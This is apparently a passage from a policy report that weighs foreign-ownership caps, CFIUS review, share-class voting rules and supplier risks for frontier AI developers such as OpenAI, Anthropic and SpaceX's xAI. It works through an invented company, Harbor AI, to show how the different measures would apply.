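| Control | Certainty | Speed | Cost to investors | Reach beyond shares | Dependence on official discretion |
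|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ownership cap | High, if the company can count its foreign shares | Immediate | High for anyone who wants more than the cap | Very low | Low |
| CFIUS review | Low in sensitive industries | One to four months, longer if the parties refile | Legal fees, delay and possible forced sale | High, but only if there is an investment to review | High |
| Mitigation agreement | Moderate once signed | Often adds months to a review | Continuing compliance and audits | High for the risks it names | High, both in writing and in enforcing it |
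| Team Telecom | Low to moderate | Up to seven months after complete answers | Delay and continuing conditions | High for licensed services | High |
| Defense-contractor rules | Moderate, because the options are known | Slow to set up | Very high under a proxy board | High, while the company wants classified work | Moderate |
| Golden share | Low, because a veto can come at any time | Very fast once it exists | Loss of control over listed decisions | High for listed decisions, otherwise low | Very high |
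| Adversary-only law | High for investors from other countries | Fast on paper, a year late for TikTok | Very high for the named countries, low for others | High if it also tests control and operations | Moderate in the text, high in practice |
| UK screening law | High about when to file, low about the result | Six weeks to five months | Filing and delay, even for British investors | Moderate to high | High |

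## Deciding what to require of foreign investors in frontier AI developers

Most of these controls could apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three American frontier AI developers with foreign investors. Choosing among the controls requires knowing how much of each company foreigners own, what rights they received with their shares, and what harm they could do. The companies have published only some of this information.

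### Who the foreign investors are

OpenAI has disclosed the least. It has put off its stock-market listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, so it has not yet had to publish the prospectus that companies issue before selling shares to the public. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, said at the end of 2025 that it owned about 11 percent of OpenAI, but OpenAI has raised more money since, so that figure may be out of date. MGX, the Abu Dhabi firm that owns part of TikTok's American venture, invested in 2024, but the size of its stake is unknown.

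Anthropic had to disclose more because its shares were due to start trading on 19 November 2026. After the offering, two American companies, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet, were to own about 14.7 percent and 13.7 percent, according to calculations from the prospectus in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. The prospectus does not individually name investors with less than 5 percent.

GIC, one of Singapore's state funds, is among the unnamed investors and has reportedly invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic. The value of its stake is not public. ICONIQ Capital, an American investor, reportedly paid $6 billion for shares later worth about $17 billion. If GIC's investment grew by the same proportion, its stake is worth about $12.8 billion, or 1.3 percent of Anthropic at the $968 billion valuation in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic has also named MGX and Qatar's sovereign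 wealth fund as investors. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a less reliable page on an investment site, adds the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix.

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), so anyone checking who owns xAI now has to look at SpaceX's owners. MGX and Qatar's fund had invested in xAI the month before and presumably received SpaceX shares.

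SpaceX may also have Chinese shareholders. Broadband Breakfast's *Frequency Forward Wants FCC Hearing on Musk's China Ties* (2025) describes a watchdog group's petition against SpaceX's $17 billion purchase of radio spectrum. The group cited reporting by ProPublica that Chinese entities had invested directly in SpaceX. SpaceX had told the FCC that only its chief executive, Elon Musk, held more than 10 percent, the level at which it had to disclose an owner.

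| Developer | Foreign investor | Size of stake | Board seats and information rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SoftBank (Japan) | About 11% at the end of 2025 | Unknown |
| OpenAI | MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic | GIC (Singapore) | Under 5%, perhaps 1.3% | Unknown |
| Anthropic | MGX, Qatar's fund, Samsung, SK hynix | Unknown, each under 5% | Unknown |
| xAI, through SpaceX | MGX, Qatar's fund, Chinese investors | Unknown, each 10% or less | Unknown |

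### Would Anthropic meet a one-fifth cap?

The Business Times' valuation uses the middle of the price range, $74 a share, which implies about 13.1 billion shares. The seven founders' holdings, listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, add up to 1.7 billion shares, or about 13 percent, including some options. The founders, Amazon and Alphabet therefore own about 41 percent together. The prospectus does not list the owners of most of the other 59 percent.

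If a cap counted equity, Anthropic's foreign share could be anywhere from about 1 percent, GIC's stake, to a theoretical maximum of 59 percent. Most of the big investors named in news reports, such as ICONIQ and Sequoia Capital, are American, so the true figure is probably well below 59 percent, but it could still be above or below 20 percent.

Amazon and Alphabet have foreign shareholders too. If foreigners owned a fifth of each company (an invented figure), they would indirectly own another 5.7 percent of Anthropic by the FCC's method of calculating equity.

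Votes are divided very differently. Each Class A share, the kind Anthropic is selling to the public, has one vote, but all of them together have only 49.9 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. A company owned by the founders holds a single Class F share with the other 50.1 percent. Amazon and Alphabet hold Class N shares, which have a claim on profits but no ordinary votes.

Foreigners would therefore need about 40 percent of the Class A shares to have a fifth of the votes. Even if foreigners bought every Class A share, the founders could outvote them.

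The most powerful share may be the single Class T share, which carries neither ordinary votes nor a claim on profits. It belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to keep the company from focusing only on profit, and it lets the trust elect four of the seven directors. If a foreign government secretly directed the trustees of a company built like this, it could choose most of the board through a single share in 13 billion, far below any ownership cap. A rule like RCA's that directors must be citizens would have to cover the trustees as well, because otherwise they could pick compliant Americans.

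Votes at SpaceX are even more concentrated. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026) gives each Class B share ten votes and lets Class B shareholders elect a majority of the board. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto* reported that Musk would control 85 percent of the votes after the listing. Since he is a US citizen, foreigners could buy every share he does not own and still have less than a fifth of the votes.

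### What an investor could do

An investor with enough votes can replace the directors and, through them, the managers who decide what to build and whom to share it with. A cap on foreign investors' votes directly limits this power, but it adds little protection at a company where American founders already hold a majority of the votes.

A much smaller shareholder can learn secrets, such as training methods, security weaknesses or the release date of a new model, through a director or board observer. The Navy had the same worry about ITT's foreign directors in 1932. A share limit does not address this risk, because a company can give a board seat to an investor who owns 2 percent.

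A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are probably the most valuable thing to steal from a developer. Someone who copies them can run the model on suitable computers without the developer's permission. A foreign investor might negotiate access to the weights through a research partnership, which a government could review. But a spy could bribe an employee or break into the company's network without owning any shares.

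Outsiders can also train a cheaper model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. In September 2025, Anthropic gave distillation as one of its reasons for cutting off Chinese-owned customers, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

Investors may also influence where a developer puts its data centers. A state fund might offer money on the understanding that some will be in its own country, where its government could cut off the power, seize the machines or pressure the staff. An investor can also fund data centers without investing in the developer. SoftBank and MGX were among the initial funders of Stargate, a venture announced in January 2025 to build data centers for OpenAI. A cap on foreign ownership of OpenAI would not limit their stakes in Stargate.

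An investor can also threaten to withhold its money. In a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wanted to seek investment from Gulf states but recognized that the prospect of more money in later rounds could give those states soft power over the company. He proposed accepting only financial investments and refusing other demands.

That policy works only if Anthropic can afford to refuse investors' demands. A cap could help by keeping a developer from relying too heavily on foreign money. But investors without votes can also threaten to withhold funding, and so can investors who have not yet bought a stake.

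### An invented developer with four foreign investors

The real holdings are mostly unknown, so an invented company, Harbor AI, shows more clearly how a one-fifth cap would work. Harbor AI has 1,000 shares with a claim on profits. Like Anthropic, it divides them into voting Class A shares, of which it has 750, and nonvoting Class N shares, of which it has 250. Its American founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes and no claim on profits.

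| Holder (invented) | Class A | Class N | Equity | Votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Japanese investment company | 120 | 0 | 12% | 8.0% |
| Gulf state fund | 60 | 0 | 6% | 4.0% |
| South Korean chipmaker | 0 | 70 | 7% | 0% |
| Chinese investor | 20 | 0 | 2% | 1.3% |
| **All foreigners** | **200** | **70** | **27%** | **13.3%** |
| Americans' ordinary holdings | 550 | 180 | 73% | 36.6% |
| Founders' special share | – | – | 0% | 50.1% |

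If the cap counts votes, Harbor AI complies easily, because foreigners hold only 13.3 percent of them. Foreigners could own 300 Class A shares and all 250 Class N shares, or 55 percent of the equity, and still have just under 20 percent of the votes.

If the cap counts equity, Harbor AI is over the limit at 27 percent. To comply, its foreign shareholders could sell 70 shares to Americans, or the company could sell 350 new shares to Americans, which would make the foreigners' 270 shares 20 percent of 1,350.

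If only adversary holders count, the foreign share is 2 percent of the equity and 1.3 percent of the votes. Harbor AI would be well within a 20 percent limit, and Japanese, Gulf and South Korean investors could buy any amount of its stock.

The foreign share of the votes can rise even when the foreign share of the equity stays the same. Anthropic's Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, under conditions set out in the prospectus. If Harbor AI has the same rule and the chipmaker sells its 70 shares to the Japanese company, foreigners will have 270 of 820 Class A shares. They will still own 27 percent of the equity, but their share of the votes will rise from 13.3 to 16.4 percent.

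A cap on ordinary votes can also leave investors with a veto. The Business Times reports that, after the founders' share has gone, Anthropic's rules would require 85 percent of all Class A shares to remove the trust's board seats. Holders of just over 15 percent could block the change. If Harbor AI had the same rule, its foreign shareholders could together block the change with their 26.7 percent of Class A. The veto would only preserve the trust's power, so it may not be dangerous. But it shows why a cap should be based on what a shareholder can do with that many votes, as Britain's 25 percent threshold is.

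A cap that counts only shares would also miss loans. Anthropic, for example, raised some of its money through convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. A foreign lender could hold notes worth a third of Harbor AI, and they would not count toward such a cap until the lender converted them. The Business Times points out that even an ordinary lender can negotiate reporting duties and vetoes without owning a share.

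### The data center that no cap would count

Now suppose Thames Telegraph, the London firm, moves into computing and rents Harbor AI the data center used to train and store its models. Thames owns no stock in Harbor AI, so the foreign share stays at 27 percent of the equity, 13.3 percent of the votes, or 2 percent if only adversaries count. But Thames's staff can enter the building where the weights are, and Thames could stop Harbor AI's work by shutting down the machines.

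Anthropic has several contracts of this kind. According to Semafor, it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for three years to use computers at SpaceX's Colossus data center in Tennessee. That is $45 billion, about ten times GIC's reported investment. SpaceX is an American company, but a cap on foreign ownership of Anthropic would not count any foreign stakes in SpaceX.

Nscale, a British cloud company, is a foreign supplier. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reported that Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from Nscale and an American company, Lambda, through 2033 and 2034. Britain is a close ally and nothing suggests that Nscale is a threat, but the contracts could matter far more to Anthropic than a foreign fund with 1 percent of its shares.

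AI developers may depend even more on their suppliers than American Marconi did on its British parent's patents, because a supplier can have physical access to the product.

### Matching the requirement to the investor

A one-fifth cap on Harbor AI's equity treats its four foreign investors alike, although they pose different risks, and does nothing about Thames. The table adds invented details about each investor.

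| Foreign company or fund | Main risk | Effect of an equity cap | More direct requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese company, 12%, with a board observer | The observer learns secrets | It may have to sell shares, but can keep the observer | A condition that removes the observer or limits what the observer can see |
| Gulf fund, 6%, wants a data center at home | Its government gains access to chips or weights | It may have to sell shares, but can still host the data center | Export licenses and security rules for the site |
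| Korean chipmaker, 7%, no votes | It delays chip deliveries in a dispute | It may have to sell shares, but remains the supplier | A second supplier |
| Chinese investor, 2% | It passes information to its government | The same as for the others | A lower limit for adversaries and no information rights |
| Thames, no shares | Its staff copy the weights | None | Access controls, encryption and inspections |

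CFIUS could impose the condition on the Japanese company's observer, but it would have more difficulty imposing it on Thames, which is not investing in Harbor AI.

A proxy board would be excessive for any of these investors. It would make more sense if the Japanese company bought control of Harbor AI, but the company would then give up most of the control it had paid for. Control also affects what investors will pay for shares. The Business Times reports that Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, wants a "much larger discount" on Anthropic's shares because of the founders' voting rights.

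Direct rules on weight security would cover the most threats. A rule could require Harbor AI to encrypt its weights, limit who can copy them and watch for large transfers out of the data center. These measures would make theft harder for a foreign shareholder, a bribed American employee or an outside hacker. They would not stop an investor with enough votes from ordering the managers to hand over the weights, so they work best alongside a rule about control of the company.

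In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department did not need to show that foreigners owned any of Anthropic. To be sure it complied, the company disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans, and restored them after the department lifted the restrictions. An export rule can therefore act quickly on the technology itself, but a broad one can seriously harm people it was not aimed at.

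### The case for a fixed cap

The best argument for a cap is that it does not depend on officials judging each investor correctly. A state fund can offer jobs, data centers or diplomatic favors in return for approval of a deal, but officials cannot approve a larger stake if the law forbids foreigners to own more than a fifth of a company. The 20 percent limit on foreign ownership of broadcasters is still binding, whereas officials can allow foreigners to exceed the limit on broadcasters' parent companies.

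Discretion can also hurt a developer that has done nothing wrong. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for companies with ties to adversary governments. A California judge called the administration's action unlawful retaliation in August, although an appeals court upheld a separate designation in September, The Business Times reports. Although the dispute was not about foreign shareholders, it gives developers a reason to prefer a numerical ownership limit, which they can check themselves, to an official's judgment.

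A cap also limits foreign ownership that builds up gradually. Suppose all of Harbor AI's shareholders are American and foreign funds begin to buy 3 percent each, with no special rights and no votes beyond those their shares carry. CFIUS normally could not review any of these passive purchases. A cap on total foreign equity would block the seventh fund's purchase, which would raise the foreign share from 18 to 21 percent.

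Foreign investors could buy shares in Anthropic from its existing shareholders. Amazon has to keep its shares for six months to a year after the offering, and after that it could sell to buyers anywhere. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was also a large shareholder before it went bankrupt. Its estate sold a stake of roughly 8 percent to institutional buyers in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to Augment. Bankrupt estates need to raise money for their creditors, so they have little reason to turn away a high foreign bid.

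However, the cap works only if the company can identify its foreign shareholders. Anthropic planned to offer its shares to the public in the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and parts of Europe. Under the FCC's current rule for public companies, Anthropic would not have to count small foreign shareholders it did not know about, so a cap meant to keep small foreign holdings from adding up would need stricter counting than radio licensees now face.

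### The case against it

Frontier AI developers need enormous amounts of money. Anthropic has committed to spend about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing. The Business Times estimates that the company's $132 billion in cash and investments, together with the money from the offering, would cover about a quarter of that. The rest will have to come from revenue, loans or new shares, and a cap would reduce the number of investors who could buy those shares.

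The size of that effect is uncertain. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to thezvi, and GIC's reported $4.5 billion is about 3 percent of that, so Anthropic could probably have replaced one such fund. The effect on OpenAI could be larger. Under a one-fifth limit, SoftBank's 11 percent stake would leave 9 percent for all other foreign investors.

New listings would also use up some of the allowance. If foreigners bought all of the roughly 825 million shares Anthropic planned to offer, they would gain about 6 percent of the company. SpaceX's *EU Prospectus Summary* (2026) allocates up to 55.6 million of its 555.6 million base shares to small investors in Europe. These investors have no realistic way to influence Grok, xAI's model, but a cap on equity would count their shares the same way as a state fund's.

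A general cap also treats investors from allied and rival countries the same. Under a one-fifth limit, the Japanese company might have to sell some of its Harbor AI shares while the Chinese investor kept all of its shares. If Harbor AI had no other foreign shareholders, the Chinese investor could raise its stake from 2 to 20 percent without breaking the rule. Lowering the cap enough to exclude hostile investors would exclude nearly all other foreign investors too, and any cap high enough for allies to invest would leave room for adversaries.

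The most serious objection to limiting foreign shareholders is that the worst outcome, theft of the weights, does not require shares. Limits might even give a false sense of security if they distracted from the developer's own defenses. This objection does not apply to open attempts to gain control, which theft prevention cannot stop. But American founders hold most of the votes at Anthropic and SpaceX, so for now foreign shareholders could not take over either company through votes.

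### What governments and companies have proposed

There appears to be no prominent proposal for a general cap on foreign ownership of frontier AI developers. American policy has moved towards treating investors differently depending on their country. In his *America First Investment Policy* memorandum of February 2025, President Trump promised a fast track for investors in advanced technology from allied and partner countries, on the condition that they avoid partnering with foreign adversaries. He also promised to restrict Chinese investment in sensitive fields, including AI.

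The memorandum criticized open-ended mitigation agreements and called for conditions that companies could complete within a set time. A company can easily do this when the condition is, for example, removing a board observer. Securing model weights is harder to complete, because attackers change their methods and the developer keeps training new models. By the time a two-year agreement ended, the models it protected might already be obsolete.

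Anthropic has adopted its own ownership test for customers. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve organizations, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by entities in China or other countries it considers adversarial. An executive told the Financial Times that this could cost Anthropic revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

The policy restricts who can use the models but not who can own the developer. Its ownership test also has the usual weakness of a percentage threshold, since a customer with a 45 percent Chinese shareholder passes even if that shareholder controls the customer.

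In the SpaceX case, Frequency Forward, the watchdog group behind the petition, asked for a hearing before the FCC granted any more licenses or spectrum. It argued that Musk's business interests in China, including a Tesla factory, left him open to Chinese influence. A cap on foreign ownership would not address that kind of dependence. Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff who now advises investors, thought the reported Chinese investment was probably legal. He expected the commission, at most, to make the Chinese investors sell.

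### No license to attach a cap to

The radio caps were conditions of a station license, but the United States requires no federal license to train or sell an AI model. If Congress limited foreign ownership of Harbor AI to a fifth and the company exceeded the limit, the government would have no license to revoke.

SpaceX is a partial exception because it holds FCC licenses. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), dated 12 May, dealt with SpaceX's application to take over spectrum and earth station licenses from EchoStar. Simpson Thacher's *Report from Washington* (2026) lists space and earth station authorizations among those whose holders must state whether a foreign adversary controls them. SpaceX will therefore have to make a disclosure that AI developers without such licenses do not. But this requirement reaches xAI's owner only because a satellite company bought xAI. If the FCC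 revoked SpaceX's licenses, it would disrupt the satellites without stopping xAI from training Grok.

Congress could require a license to train the most capable models and make a foreign-ownership cap one of its conditions. It would then have to define which models needed a license, and an agency would have to issue, renew and revoke the licenses. That would be a large system to build just for an ownership rule, though Congress might want licensing for other reasons, such as safety testing.

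Enforcing the cap through government contracts would be simpler, since officials could refuse to buy from a developer that exceeded it. But this would have no effect on a developer that gave up government work, or on one the government had already stopped buying from. In February 2026, for example, the President ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

Congress could instead pass a law like the one it used against TikTok, penalizing companies that kept supplying the developer. Cloud providers would be an obvious target, because a frontier AI developer cannot train its models without computing power. The penalties could be as effective as revoking a license, if the President enforced them.

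A developer could also put the limit in its charter, as RCA did, without waiting for Congress. One model is Anthropic's Class N shares, which have no ordinary votes while a strategic partner owns them and generally gain votes when an unrelated buyer acquires them. Harbor AI could write a similar rule based on nationality, under which a share would lose its vote when a foreigner bought it and regain it when an American did. Foreigners could then supply as much money as Harbor AI needed without being able to vote.

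The rule would have the same weakness as RCA's. Founders with 50.1 percent of the votes could vote for an amendment removing it if a foreign investor offered them enough money. To prevent that, the government would need the right to veto such an amendment, which it could get through a golden share limited to that question.
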